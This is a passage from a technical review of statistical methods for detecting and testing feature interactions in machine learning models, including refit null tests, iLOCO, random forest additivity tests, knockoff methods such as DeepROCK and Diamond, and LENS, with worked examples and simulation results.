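Friedman and Popescu designed the split incentive for tree ensembles. A tree normally uses the split with the largest estimated improvement. The incentive multiplies this improvement by a factor κ > 1 for every feature that already appears higher on the path. Suppose the second split in the earlier tree would improve the fit by 100 with x₁ and by 102 with its copy x₂. Without the incentive, the tree splits on x₂. With κ = 1.05, the score for x₁ rises to 105, so the tree splits on x₁ again and no interaction arises. The copy can still appear in other trees or on other paths.

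The incentive can also suppress a real interaction if splitting on the partner is only slightly better than splitting again on a feature already on the path. Friedman and Popescu therefore recommend the largest κ that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data. This protects interactions that help prediction, but accuracy can't be used to check that the false ones are gone, because they hardly affect it. Their simulated example has independent features, so it doesn't test the incentive. The incentive also doesn't prevent proxy pairs. After a split on x₂, a tree can split on x₃, a copy of x₁, when the real interaction is with x₁. Neither feature has yet appeared on the path, so the incentive doesn't favor x₁ over x₃.

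Separate main-effect terms work with more kinds of model. If an additive model has already captured x₁², nothing is left for x₁x₂ to explain. The terms must be flexible enough to fit such curves. The linear terms in Friedman and Popescu's rule ensembles capture straight-line effects but leave a curve like x₁² to the rules. However, flexible terms can also absorb real interactions. For x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the best additive approximation explains 99% of the variance, so a detector that uses only residuals must find the interaction in the remaining 1%.

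ALE avoids most extrapolation by making small changes around real rows. In the GADGET simulations described earlier, this made the choice of partner more reliable under strong correlation. But ALE can't correct what the model has learned within the data, and its surface is unreliable in cells with no rows. Molnar and colleagues also note that ALE can produce unintuitive plots even for simple linear models with interactions.

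Conditional sampling replaces a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the rest of the row, which requires a model of how each feature depends on the others. Hooker and Mentch could calculate that dependence exactly in their simulation, but note that this is very rarely possible. Molnar and colleagues also warn that some conditional methods assign an effect to a feature the model never uses, because that feature carries information about one the model does use.

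For this reason, replacing the averages in the H-statistic with conditional ones can create a false interaction. Take the additive model x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9. Among rows with a given x₁, the average of x₂ is 0.9x₁, so the average prediction is 1.9x₁. Likewise, the average prediction for a given x₂ is 1.9x₂. Subtracting both averages from the surface x₁ + x₂ leaves −0.9(x₁ + x₂), which gives a squared H of 0.81 for a model with no interaction. Each average includes part of the other feature's effect, so the subtraction removes that part twice. Hooker's decomposition avoids this by fitting the main effects jointly.

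Grouping treats correlated features as a single input. The detector changes all the features in a group together, using combinations of values from real rows, and tests whether the group interacts with features outside it. This works best when correlation is strong within groups and weak between them. It suits data such as the smartphone study that Molnar and colleagues describe, whose 1,821 features fall into categories such as app use and music listening. However, the analyst can't tell which feature in a group is responsible for an interaction, or detect interactions between features in the same group. The results are also hard to interpret if the groups have no clear meaning.

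Removing near-copies of features before training gives a simpler model, and Sorokina and colleagues do this before testing for interactions. The remaining feature then stands for the ones it replaced. If the true interaction is between two near-copies, removing one turns x₁x₂ into something very close to x₁², and the interaction disappears from the model.

One way to refit is to remove or shuffle a feature, retrain the model, and compare the errors. This keeps the test inputs within the real distribution, but the new model can recover the lost signal from a correlated feature. In simulations by Hooker and Mentch, the importance of x₁ and x₂ fell as their correlation rose, the opposite of the error they had found without refitting. They consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle correlated features as a group before retraining.

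The other kind of refitting trains a second model on new data and checks whether it learns the same interaction. Gao and Sun tried this with an additive target and 50 features, two of which were noisy copies of features that mattered. When they judged pairs by their strength in a single neural network, half of the runs returned at least one false pair. Requiring a second network to reproduce the pattern reduced this to 15%. With independent features, the same test returned no false pairs. Some of the remaining errors may occur because the networks extrapolate in the same way even when trained on different samples, which a second fit can't reveal. The method also requires training an additional model and leaves less data for each.

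### When two features never differ

If x₂ equals x₁ in every row, then x₁², x₁x₂, x₂² and any weighted average of them are identical on all the data. They have the same error on every training and test set, however large. A detector can still determine which version a model contains by setting x₁ and x₂ to different values. But the answer reflects the learning algorithm, for example the order in which it considers the features, because every version fits the data equally well. If the algorithm always produces the same version, the interaction will replicate perfectly and still be no evidence about the target function. The same is true when one feature is any fixed one-to-one function of the other.

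An interaction between two correlated features can be estimated if the features differ in at least a few rows, but the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many such rows there are. Suppose that two features take the values −1 and 1 and agree in 99% of 1,000 rows. The two combinations in which they disagree then have only about five rows each. If the outcome has a noise standard deviation of 1, the contrast between the averages of the four combinations has a standard error of about 0.64, compared with 0.13 if the rows were spread equally among them. Reaching a standard error of 0.13 with 99% agreement would take about 25 times as many rows.

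When the data contain no rows where one input varies without the other, the analyst needs outside knowledge to tell whether they could vary separately. A house's floor area in square metres and in square feet cannot, so asking whether they interact is pointless and the analyst can drop one. Two drugs that doctors always prescribe together may also have identical columns in a dataset, but patients could take either one alone. A trial that gives some patients only the first drug and others only the second would supply the two missing combinations.

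## Testing against models that contain no interaction

A fitted model also fits noise, so nearly every pair of features gets a nonzero interaction score. The amount that noise adds to a score depends on the amount of data, the strength of the noise and the flexibility of the model, so a threshold that suits one model can be far too low for another. Choosing a threshold therefore requires the score's null distribution, which is its distribution when no interaction exists. Classical analysis of variance has a formula for the null distribution, but the H-statistic does not, so *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* simulates it.

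### Refitting on outcomes without interactions

Friedman and Popescu create artificial data sets that resemble the original one but have an additive target. The method is a variant of the parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit an additive model to the training data, for example by allowing each tree only one split.
2. Compute its residuals and shuffle them among the rows.
3. Give each row a new outcome, the sum of its own additive prediction and the residual it received.
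4. Train the full model on the new outcomes, with the same settings as the original.
5. Compute H in the new model, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose an additive model predicts 12 and 20 for two rows whose outcomes are 15 and 19. The residuals are 3 and −1, and swapping them gives new outcomes of 11 and 23. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method instead draws each label at random with the probability that the additive model predicts.

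The feature values don't change, so their correlations stay intact. A model trained on the artificial outcomes can therefore represent a main effect as an interaction between near-copies, just as the original model can. This also raises the null values that a real interaction has to exceed. But the artificial data contain no true interaction for a proxy pair to reflect, so a proxy pair in the original model can still score far above its null values.

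Friedman and Popescu tested the method on 5,000 rows with 100 independent features, eight of which affected the outcome about equally. The first three interacted jointly, x₄ interacted with x₅, x₆ had a strongly curved main effect, and x₇ and x₈ had linear effects. The noise had half the standard deviation of the target function. After ten null runs, they compared the total H of each of the first ten features with its null mean and standard deviation. The values for x₁, x₂ and x₃ were far above the null mean, and those for x₄ and x₅ were lower but still clearly above it. There was no evidence of interactions for x₆ to x₁₀, so the curve in x₆ did not produce a false positive. The pairwise and three-way statistics then correctly showed which features interacted with each other.

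This was an easy case, because the interactions were either strong or absent. Friedman and Popescu acknowledge that the distinction is seldom so sharp in real targets. In data on house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, the number of rooms interacted with pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio, but nobody knows the true interactions in that data.

### What the refit test assumes

The additive model should be the closest function to the target that contains no interactions. If it misses part of a curved main effect, shuffling scatters that part among the rows as noise. The refitted models then have less curvature to misrepresent as an interaction, so the null values can be too low. The null values can also be too low if the additive model overfits, because its residuals then understate the noise. A strong real interaction makes the null values too high, because the additive model leaves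 it in the residuals, where it becomes extra noise that can hide weaker interactions.

Shuffling also assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every row. If claims vary more among young drivers, for example, shuffling spreads the extra variation across all ages. The null models then won't reproduce the false interactions that noise creates among young drivers.

Strictly, the null hypothesis is that the target contains no interactions at all. If x₁ and x₂ interact, this hypothesis is false even when the analyst is testing a different pair. A high H for x₁ and x₆ might then occur because the model has spread the interaction between x₁ and x₂ over other features.

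Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* calls the test model-specific because it requires a version of the model without the interaction. Friedman and Popescu disagree, because any additive model can supply the predictions in step 1, even if the full model is of another type. More seriously, the analyst needs the training data and training procedure, and so can't apply the test to a model that only returns predictions.

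### P-values and the cost of many pairs

A p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With B refits, the usual estimate is

p = (1 + number of refits that score at least as high as the original model) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 refits score at least as high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B refits, p cannot be below 1/(B + 1), so Friedman and Popescu's ten runs could not have given a p-value below 0.09.

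Testing many pairs requires much smaller p-values. If none of the 1,225 pairs among 50 features interacts, about 61 will still have p-values below 0.05. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries in the list of reported interactions. For m pairs, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most

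0.05 × k / (m × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

It then keeps the first k pairs. The p-values can depend on one another because they all come from the same models, but the false discovery rate is still at most 5%. The factor c guarantees this by making the threshold stricter. For 1,225 pairs, c is 7.69, so keeping three pairs requires p-values of at most 0.000016.

Gao and Sun calculate that this takes about 63,000 refits, or five days on one graphics card at seven seconds each. The same formula gives the minimum for other cases:

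| Features | Pairs | Refits to keep one pair | Refits to keep three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4,000 | 1,300 |
| 30 | 435 | 58,000 | 19,000 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 188,000 | 63,000 |

With 100 refits and 1,225 pairs, no pair can pass the correction. Even if every pair scored higher than all its null values, each p-value would be 0.0099, which is above the correction's most lenient threshold of 0.0065. Gao and Sun ran the test with 100 refits on 440 simulated data sets, and no pair passed in any of them.

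One shortcut is to fit a normal curve to the null scores and read the p-value from it. But a score with a p-value of 0.000016 lies more than four standard deviations above the mean, where 100 refits provide no information about the true shape of the null distribution. Another shortcut is to test the total H of each feature first. Keeping three of 50 features this way takes only about 1,500 refits, but the analyst still has to find which features those three interact with, and the guarantee for the first step doesn't cover that search.

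### iLOCO: removing the features

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, remove features from the model instead of removing interactions from the data. Let Δ₁ be the increase in test error after retraining without x₁, Δ₂ the increase without x₂, and Δ₁₂ the increase without both. The score is

iLOCO = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

Suppose that the two features are independent, that each equals −1 or 1, and that the error is the mean squared error. If the target is x₁x₂, removing either feature makes the product unpredictable and raises the error by 1. Removing the other as well doesn't raise it further, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the target is x₁ + x₂, removing either feature raises the error by 1 and removing both raises it by 2, so the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

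When features are correlated, the score can be nonzero even for an additive target. For x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features and a correlation of ρ, the score is −2ρ(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.9 it is −3.42, because each feature can largely replace the other and the error rises sharply only when both are missing. Little and colleagues suggest using strongly negative scores to find features that are important but correlated. At ρ = −0.5, however, the score is +0.5, which falsely suggests an interaction.

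This may explain one of their results. They coded the categories in a car evaluation dataset as 15 yes-or-no columns, and one of the strongest interactions they found was between "4 doors" and "5+ doors". No car can be in both categories, so the two columns are negatively correlated, and the data have no examples of the combination needed to reveal an interaction.

Little and colleagues compute the score separately for each test row to get a confidence interval. The interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, and the interaction is significant if the interval excludes zero. The simplest version trains the models on half of the data and tests them on the other half. It assumes that the rows are independent and that extreme values do not dominate the scores.

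The interval describes only the models already trained. For two irrelevant features, those models still differ slightly by chance, so the pair's score is not exactly zero, and enough test rows will make it significant. In Gao and Sun's experiments, 67% of the pairs this version falsely detected consisted of two irrelevant features.

Fifty features would require 1,276 models, so Little and colleagues also offer a faster version. It trains thousands of small models on minipatches, which are random subsets of the rows and features. To predict a row without x₁, it averages the models trained on neither that row nor x₁, so no retraining is necessary. With 10,000 rows and 500 features, this took 194 seconds, compared with 5,481 for the version that splits the data.

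The minipatch version has a bias that more models cannot remove. Take ten independent features with variance 1, five of which have a coefficient of 2 in an additive target, and let each small model use two features. Each relevant feature is then in a fifth of the models, so the average prediction contains only a fifth of its effect. Now remove two irrelevant features. The models that remain use the relevant features more often, and the error falls:

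| Models in the average | Share using a given relevant feature | Squared error, excluding noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2/10 | 12.80 |
| Those without one irrelevant feature | 2/9 | 12.10 |
| Those without either irrelevant feature | 2/8 | 11.25 |

The score is −0.70 − 0.70 + 1.55 = 0.15, although neither feature affects the outcome. Gao and Sun identified this mechanism and found that even 100,000 minipatches did not shorten the list of false pairs.

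Little and colleagues checked their 90% intervals in 50 simulated repetitions. With enough data, the intervals from the split version contained the true score at least 90% of the time, and the minipatch intervals contained it slightly more often than intended. This is good evidence that the intervals are accurate for the score, but the true score of a non-interacting pair may not be zero.

Little and colleagues also tested how often each method ranked the pair x₁ and x₂ first, using 500 rows and ten features. When the target contained x₁x₂, both versions of iLOCO did better than the H-statistic, iterative random forests and a Shapley-based index. In another test the target contained x₁x₂x₃ instead, and they counted x₁ and x₂ as a non-interacting pair, although all three pairs in that product interact under the definition in the first section. The split version of iLOCO ranked x₁ and x₂ first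 in about a quarter of the runs, which they attribute to the small sample. A simpler explanation is that the three pairs are interchangeable, so each should come first about a third of the time.

### Additivity tests in random forests

Little and colleagues describe their intervals as the first statistical inference for feature interactions. But Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, had already derived tests for one type of model. For the pair x₁ and x₂, their null hypothesis is

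F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = F₁(x₁, x₃) + F₂(x₂, x₃) at every point of a chosen grid,

where x₃ can stand for all the other features together. They call this partial additivity. Total additivity means that F is a sum of single-feature functions, or of functions of separate groups of features.

The test computes the forest's predictions on the grid, subtracts the part that an additive function could explain, and checks whether the remainders are larger than chance would produce. If each tree uses a small random subsample of the rows, the forest's predictions approximately follow a normal distribution across training samples. Differences among the trees show how much the remainders would vary with new training data, without training a second forest. The test scales the remainders by that variation, combines their squares into one number, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution.

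Because the test accounts for variation between training samples, a rejection is evidence that a retrained forest would learn the interaction again. It is weaker evidence that the target function contains the interaction, since a forest's average prediction can be biased. Mentch and Hooker recommend keeping the grid away from the edges of the data, where forests predict poorly, and away from individual training points, where fully grown trees overfit and can create apparent interactions.

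They measured the test's power, the share of simulated data sets in which it detects a real interaction. Each data set had 500 rows, with features between 0 and 1:

| Target and grid | Noise SD 0.5 | Noise SD 0.25 | Noise SD 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, 16 points | 8.5% | 70% | 100% |
| x₁x₂, 100 points | 31% | 93% | 100% |
| x₁x₂x₃, 27 points | 0.1% | 0.7% | 95% |
| x₁x₂x₃, 125 points | 0.2% | 2.8% | 99.8% |

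With noisy data, the test almost never detected the three-way product. When the null hypothesis was true, the smaller grids gave false positives in at most 1.4% of the data sets, well below the intended 5%. Mentch and Hooker explain that forests with too few trees overestimate the variation, so the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely.

Larger grids make that variation harder to estimate, as a later review, *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), also notes. For these grids, Mentch and Hooker project the remainders onto a few random directions, compute a p-value, and average the p-values from many such projections. With 1,000 projections, they reject the null hypothesis if the average is below 0.485. This cutoff is correct only if the p-values are nearly independent, but they all come from one forest. A correlation of 0.06 between them would lower the correct cutoff to about 0.38. The false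 positive rate in the simulations still stayed below 7%, probably because the overestimated variation offset the high cutoff.

They applied the tests to changes in the population of the wood thrush, a North American songbird. Ornithologists suspected that mercury and acid deposition interacted. The statistic for this pair was 41.0, against a cutoff of 21.0, and the average p-value from random projections was 0.006. The interaction between soil pH and the two kinds of deposition was also significant, with an average p-value of 0.225, below even the stricter cutoff.

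### The interaction difference test

Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, propose a test that works with any model and needs no refits. For a feature x₁, the null hypothesis is

f = PD₁ + PD₋₁,

up to a constant, which means that x₁ interacts with no other feature. For a set of features, the right-hand side is the sum of their separate partial dependence curves and the partial dependence on all the remaining features. The R Project's *IADT* page, which describes the software, states explicitly that this hypothesis concerns the prediction model.

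The statistic is the variance of f minus the variance of the right-hand side. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent features equal to −1 or 1, the variances are 3 and 2, so the difference is 1. To get a p-value, Welchowski and Edelmann use the identity

Var(A) − Var(B) = Cov(A + B, A − B).

The covariance is an average over test rows, so dividing it by its standard error gives an ordinary Z-test.

However, two different functions can have the same variance. This can happen with (x₁ − x₂)², the function that pushed the squared H above 1. Suppose each feature is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and the features differ in 14.6% of the rows, spread evenly over the six unequal combinations. Both variances are then 0.79, so the statistic is zero despite a strong interaction. H doesn't have this problem because it measures the variance of the difference between the functions instead of the difference between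 their variances.

The false positive rate is also less certain than the simulations suggest. In simulations with linear models, it stayed at the intended 5%, even with strongly correlated features. But the fitted models had no terms for the interactions under test, so f and its additive version were identical except for rounding errors. Welchowski warns in *testIAD mpfr*, a page of the software's documentation, that numerical precision affects the false positive rate. A flexible model would have learned some interaction from noise, and with enough test rows the test would detect it. The proof assumes that such interactions shrink quickly as the data grow, which usually requires a training set much larger than the test set, but in the simulations the two were the same size.

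A second version of the test uses the real outcomes. Its null hypothesis is that the interactions do not reduce the model's squared prediction error. Welchowski and Edelmann tested this version with a spline model that could learn pairwise interactions. The false positive rate was slightly below 5%, and with 100 rows the test detected the interaction in Friedman's test function more than 80% of the time. This is better evidence because the model could have learned a false interaction.

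This version can still give wrong results when features are correlated. In the earlier near-copy example, the target is x₁² but the model has learned x₁x₂. Both partial dependence curves are flat, so removing the interaction removes everything the model has learned. The prediction error rises sharply, so the test confirms an interaction that the target doesn't contain.

### Significance, size and prediction error

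A p-value measures the evidence that an interaction is not zero, but it is a poor guide to the interaction's size. For two yes-or-no features whose four combinations are equally common, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the four-cell contrast is 4/√N for N rows. With a million rows, a contrast of 0.02 is five standard errors from zero and highly significant, although it may be too small to affect any decision. With 1,000 rows, a contrast ten times larger, 0.2, is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not show that the interaction is absent or unimportant.

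For many purposes, it is better to test whether the interaction exceeds a minimum size. The analyst subtracts that minimum from the estimate before dividing by the standard error. Gao and Sun set the minimum at 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions, which corresponds to a change of about 1.2% in the claim rate for their French motor insurance model. An actuary might choose a different value, since the smallest effect worth including in a tariff is a business decision.

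Many analysts instead keep adding pairs until the error on validation data stops falling. This is a reasonable way to build a predictive model, but it doesn't control the false discovery rate. A false pair can lower the error by fitting what remains of a main effect or by acting as a proxy for a true pair. Other false pairs hardly raise the error. In one of Gao and Sun's simulations, only three pairs interacted. They ranked the pairs with FAST and used validation error to decide how many to keep. In every run they kept 20, the maximum they allowed. An analyst can check for this problem by running the same selection on Friedman and Popescu's artificial outcomes, where every selected pair is false.

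## Controlling false discoveries across many pairs

Testing 1,225 pairs by refitting takes tens of thousands of models. Knockoff methods and LENS, which Gao and Sun propose, also aim to limit the false discovery rate but need only one or two models. Knockoff methods add synthetic features to the training data and count how often pairs containing them score highly. LENS trains a second model on separate data and checks whether it learns the same interactions.

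A short list with few errors matters most when each entry is expensive to check. Yang Lu, who helped develop the knockoff method Diamond, says biologists can perhaps afford experiments on 10 gene interactions, but usually not on 100 or 1,000 (University of Wisconsin-Madison, *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*).

### How knockoffs work

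A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, used such copies to select single features:

1. Create a knockoff of every feature without looking at the outcomes.
2. Train one model on the original features and the knockoffs together.
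3. Score all of them. Give each feature the larger of its own score and its knockoff's score, with a minus sign if the knockoff scored higher.
4. Find the lowest cutoff t at which the number of values at or below −t, divided by the number at or above t, is no more than the target rate. Keep the features at or above t.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of values at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features lie at or above t. If 40 features pass the cutoff and 4 have values at or below −t, about 4 of the 40 are false discoveries, or 10%. Barber and Candès prove that adding 1 to the count of values at or below −t, which gives 5/40 here, keeps the false discovery rate below the target. With a target of 20%, this stricter rule selects either no features or at least five.

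Shuffling a column is easier than constructing a knockoff, but it fails when features are correlated. Suppose x₂ is correlated with x₁, but only x₁ affects the outcome. A model can use x₂ as a partial substitute for x₁. A shuffled copy of x₂ loses the correlation with x₁, so x₂ will usually score higher than the copy and look relevant. A knockoff of x₂ keeps the correlation, so it is as good a substitute for x₁ as x₂ is.

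Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. For normally distributed features, a formula gives suitable knockoffs. Each knockoff should resemble its original as little as possible, because a model can't distinguish near-copies. But strong correlation between the features limits how much the knockoffs can differ from their originals. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, if both knockoffs are equally correlated with their originals, that correlation must be at least 0.8. Relevant features then often don't score higher than their knockoffs, and the method misses them.

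The 2015 method assumes a linear model and needs more rows than features. *Panning for Gold*, by Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), removed both restrictions. Their version, model-X knockoffs, allows any relation between the features and the outcome, but it assumes that the joint distribution of the features is known. They consider this assumption reasonable when an experimenter sets the features' values, or when many additional rows without outcomes are available, as is common in genetics.

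### DeepROCK: knockoffs for pairs in a network

Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, adapted the idea to pairs of features in a neural network. The network's first layer merges each feature with its knockoff into a single number,

z × feature + z′ × knockoff,

where the weights z and z′ start out equal. Training then gives more weight to whichever of the two helps prediction more. The remaining layers are those of an ordinary network.

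After training, DeepROCK scores every pair except those that join a feature to its own knockoff. With 30 features, that makes 1,740 pairs: 435 with two originals, 870 with one original and one knockoff, and 435 with two knockoffs. It computes the scores from either the network's weights or the second derivatives of the network's output.

To set the cutoff, DeepROCK uses a count from research on cross-linked peptides. If two features are both irrelevant, replacing either or both with knockoffs makes no difference on average. Each false pair of two irrelevant originals should therefore come with three high-scoring pairs that contain knockoffs, one of which contains two. If only one feature is relevant, only the irrelevant one has an equivalent knockoff, so each false pair should come with one pair that contains a knockoff. Together, these give

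estimated false pairs = pairs with at least one knockoff − 2 × pairs with two knockoffs.

Suppose that 40 original pairs score above some cutoff, along with 12 pairs that contain a knockoff, 3 of which contain two. The estimate is 12 − 6 = 6 false pairs, or 15% of the 40. (DeepROCK's published formula divides by all 52 pairs above the cutoff, which gives a more lenient 12%. Diamond divides by the 40.)

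This count has no counterpart for two relevant features that don't interact. Their knockoffs carry no extra information about the outcome, so pairs of these knockoffs tend to score lower than the false pair they should represent. Chen and colleagues found that raw interaction scores did let through too many false pairs. They therefore divide each pair's score by the geometric mean of its two features' individual importance:

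corrected score = |pair score| / √(|importance of x₁| × |importance of x₂|).

For example, a pair with a raw score of 3 and individual importances of 9 and 4 gets a corrected score of 3/6 = 0.5. A knockoff pair with a raw score of 0.03 and importances of 0.09 and 0.04 also gets 0.5. The division makes the two pairs comparable, but, as with the H-statistic, strong main effects lower the score of a real interaction.

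Chen and colleagues tested DeepROCK on the ten functions from the NID experiment, adding 20 irrelevant features to the original ten features. The corrected scores kept the false discovery rate well below the target of 20%. Merging each feature with its knockoff in the first layer let the method find many more true pairs.

### Diamond: other models and a different correction

In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025), Chen, Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to tree ensembles, transformers and several other kinds of model. Their method, Diamond, takes interaction scores from an existing detector, such as TreeSHAP for trees or averaged second derivatives for networks.

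Chen and colleagues argue that such scores mix main effects into interactions. Second derivatives are zero for an exactly additive model, so for that detector the mixing must come from the fitted model, which contains small false interactions between features with strong main effects. Diamond estimates this contamination with a regression across all the pairs, including those with knockoffs:

pair score = curve in the importance of x₁ + curve in the importance of x₂ + adjustment for the particular features + remainder.

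The corrected score is the raw score minus the regression's prediction. If the regression predicts 5 for two important features and their raw score is 5.2, the corrected score is 0.2. Two unimportant features with a prediction of 0.4 and a raw score of 0.6 also get 0.2. Unlike DeepROCK's division, this subtraction doesn't automatically shrink the score of a real interaction between features with strong main effects.

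On the same ten functions, Diamond kept the false discovery rate below 20% with every type of model, but only with the correction. Even a convolutional network, which suits tabular data poorly, produced few false pairs, although it missed more true ones. Three simpler methods, two of them based on permutation p-values, exceeded the 20% target.

Neither paper proves that the pair count controls the false discovery rate, so these simulations are the main evidence. They are weakest on knockoffs for correlated features, because the simulated features are independent. Chen and colleagues report that Diamond worked even with deliberately invalid knockoffs, which they made by shuffling each column. However, shuffling an independent feature produces an almost perfectly valid knockoff, so this result is little evidence about what happens when knockoffs fail to reproduce real correlations. Their comparison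 of four knockoff generators was also an easy test, since there were no correlations to reproduce.

Chen and colleagues then applied Diamond to three medical and biological datasets. For 442 patients with diabetes, three types of model picked out the interaction between body mass index and triglycerides as a predictor of how the disease progresses. As support, Chen and colleagues cite studies that link high values of both to a higher risk of diabetes. Two separate main effects would produce the same association, so those studies don't confirm an interaction.

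The evidence is better for the fruit fly enhancers that Basu and colleagues had analysed with random forests. Of Diamond's top five pairs, three were on a list of well-established physical interactions between proteins for a standard network and for both tree models, and all five were for a transformer. None of the permutation methods' top five pairs were on the list, so the overlap isn't just due to the list being very broad. In the third application, which predicted mortality from 35 measurements of 14,407 Americans, earlier research directly supported three of the top ten pairs.

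Chen and colleagues explain some of the remaining pairs by transitive effects. For instance, the proteins Twist and Zeste both interact with several other proteins, which might make them appear to interact with each other. But x₁ and x₃ do not interact in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, although both interact with x₂. A transitive pair is therefore a false discovery unless the two features also have their own joint effect. Such explanations are also easy to find, since Twist and Zeste alone have six possible intermediaries.

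### When the feature distribution is unknown

Outside controlled experiments, an analyst has to estimate the joint distribution of the features, usually with a generative model. If the knockoffs miss a dependence between features, irrelevant features can systematically outscore their knockoffs, and the list will contain more errors than reported. According to *Variable Selection with FDR Control for Noisy Data*, earlier work found that knockoffs tolerate some error in the estimated feature distribution. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists controlling false discoveries when that distribution is unknown or misspecified as a research question, even when the model of the outcome is accurate.

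Knockoffs are also random draws, so running the method again on the same data can produce a different list. *Grace-AKO* describes a common remedy, which is to combine the results from several sets of knockoffs.

### LENS: checking for the same pattern in a second model

LENS needs no model of the feature distribution. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts, and train the first model on one of them.
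2. For each pair, compute the partial dependence surface on a grid and remove the main effects. The remaining table is the pair's interaction pattern, and the root mean square of its cells is the pair's strength.
3. Set the minimum size that each pair must reach, then train a second model of the same kind on another part of the data.
4. With the rows of the third part, measure how much of each pattern the second model reproduces.
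5. Keep the pairs whose reproduced strength is significantly above the minimum, after a Benjamini–Yekutieli correction over all pairs.

The share reproduced compares the two models' tables cell by cell:

share = average of (first table × second table) / average of (first table)².

Suppose x₁ has two values, x₂ has three, and all six cells have equal weight. The table below shows the patterns for the first value of x₁. All the signs are reversed for the second value.

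| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +6 | −6 | 0 | |
| Second model, similar pattern | +4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 75% |
| Second model, different pattern | +3 | +3 | −6 | 0% |

In the last row, the second model also contains a fairly strong interaction, 4.2 compared with 4.9 in the first model. But the two patterns have nothing in common, so LENS does not count it as a replication.

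Multiplying the share by the pair's strength in the first model gives the reproduced strength. This must exceed a quarter of that original strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all the pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. In the French motor insurance data, the last two limits were 0.010 and 0.012 on the log scale of the claim rate. For the two pairs below, the limit based on the pair's own strength was higher, so it decided the result:

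| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in the first model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Share reproduced | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Minimum required | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Result | Kept | Rejected |

Most of the interaction between age and brand came from new cars of one brand, B12. The first model predicted 2.3 times as many claims for them as the main effects imply, and the ratio was nearly the same in the second model. The pattern also appears in the raw data, where new B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and at most 0.19 for new cars of other brands. When Gao and Sun repeated the analysis with five different splits of the data, the second model reproduced at least 78% of the age and brand pattern each time, but at most 21% of the age and region pattern.

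On average, LENS kept 12 of the 36 pairs. Adding them to an additive model gave about 90% of the improvement in predictions that came from adding all 36. Adding the same number of pairs, chosen only by their strength in the first model, gave about 71%. This is good evidence that replication identifies useful interactions in real data, where nobody knows which pairs truly interact.

### Why LENS needs a minimum size

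Replication removes noise but not bias. Let s be the value that the learning algorithm produces on average in one cell of the table, and let e₁ and e₂ be the independent errors of the two models, each averaging zero. Then

average of (s + e₁)(s + e₂) = s²,

average of (s + e₁)² = s² + variance of e₁.

The interaction strength measured in a single model includes noise, which comparing two models cancels on average. The comparison still leaves s, the part the two models have in common, whether it comes from a real interaction or from a bias they share.

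The false interaction in the three-leaf tree described earlier is such a bias, and a second tree of that shape reproduces 100% of it. The reproduced share would still be 100% if the interaction were a thousand times weaker. Gao and Sun prove that, with enough data, a rule based on this share alone will keep every pattern that both models have in common, however weak.

Comparing each pair with the others doesn't prevent false discoveries when the target is additive, because every pair's pattern is then faint. In one simulation with 50 features and no interactions, LENS kept an average of 403 pairs without the 2% floor and none with it. It kept the false pairs because the neural networks made very similar small errors.

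The floor also reduced the number of pairs LENS kept on two credit datasets, each with 253 pairs, where flexible models predicted no better than additive ones. With the floor, LENS kept an average of two pairs on one dataset and five on the other. Without it, LENS kept 23 and 35, and adding those pairs to an additive model made its predictions worse.

Gao and Sun prove that the false discovery rate is at most 5% once there are enough evaluation rows. A false discovery is a reported pair whose reproduced strength in the analyst's two trained models is not above the minimum. In practice, the minimum matters much more than the significance level, so anyone using LENS should choose it with more care. The insurance data had 179,000 evaluation rows, and the standard error for age and brand was only 0.0002. In the simulations, raising the level from 1% to 20% changed none of the lists.

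### LENS and Diamond on the same data

Gao and Sun compared LENS with five other methods on simulated data with 20,000 rows and 50 features. Each LENS model saw only a third of the rows. In the design with three interactions, the target contained 1.5x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.75x₅x₆ and the main effects of three other features. Two further designs included two noisy copies of relevant features, each correlated at 0.9 with its original. The first two columns of results cover data with no interactions, where any returned pair was false, and show the share of runs in which a method returned at least one pair. The other columns show the average share of returned pairs that were false, followed by the share of true pairs found.

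| Method | No interactions | No interactions, with copies | Three interactions | One interaction, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 10% | 5% | 1% / 100% | 67% / 100% |
| LENS, network | 0% | 15% | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
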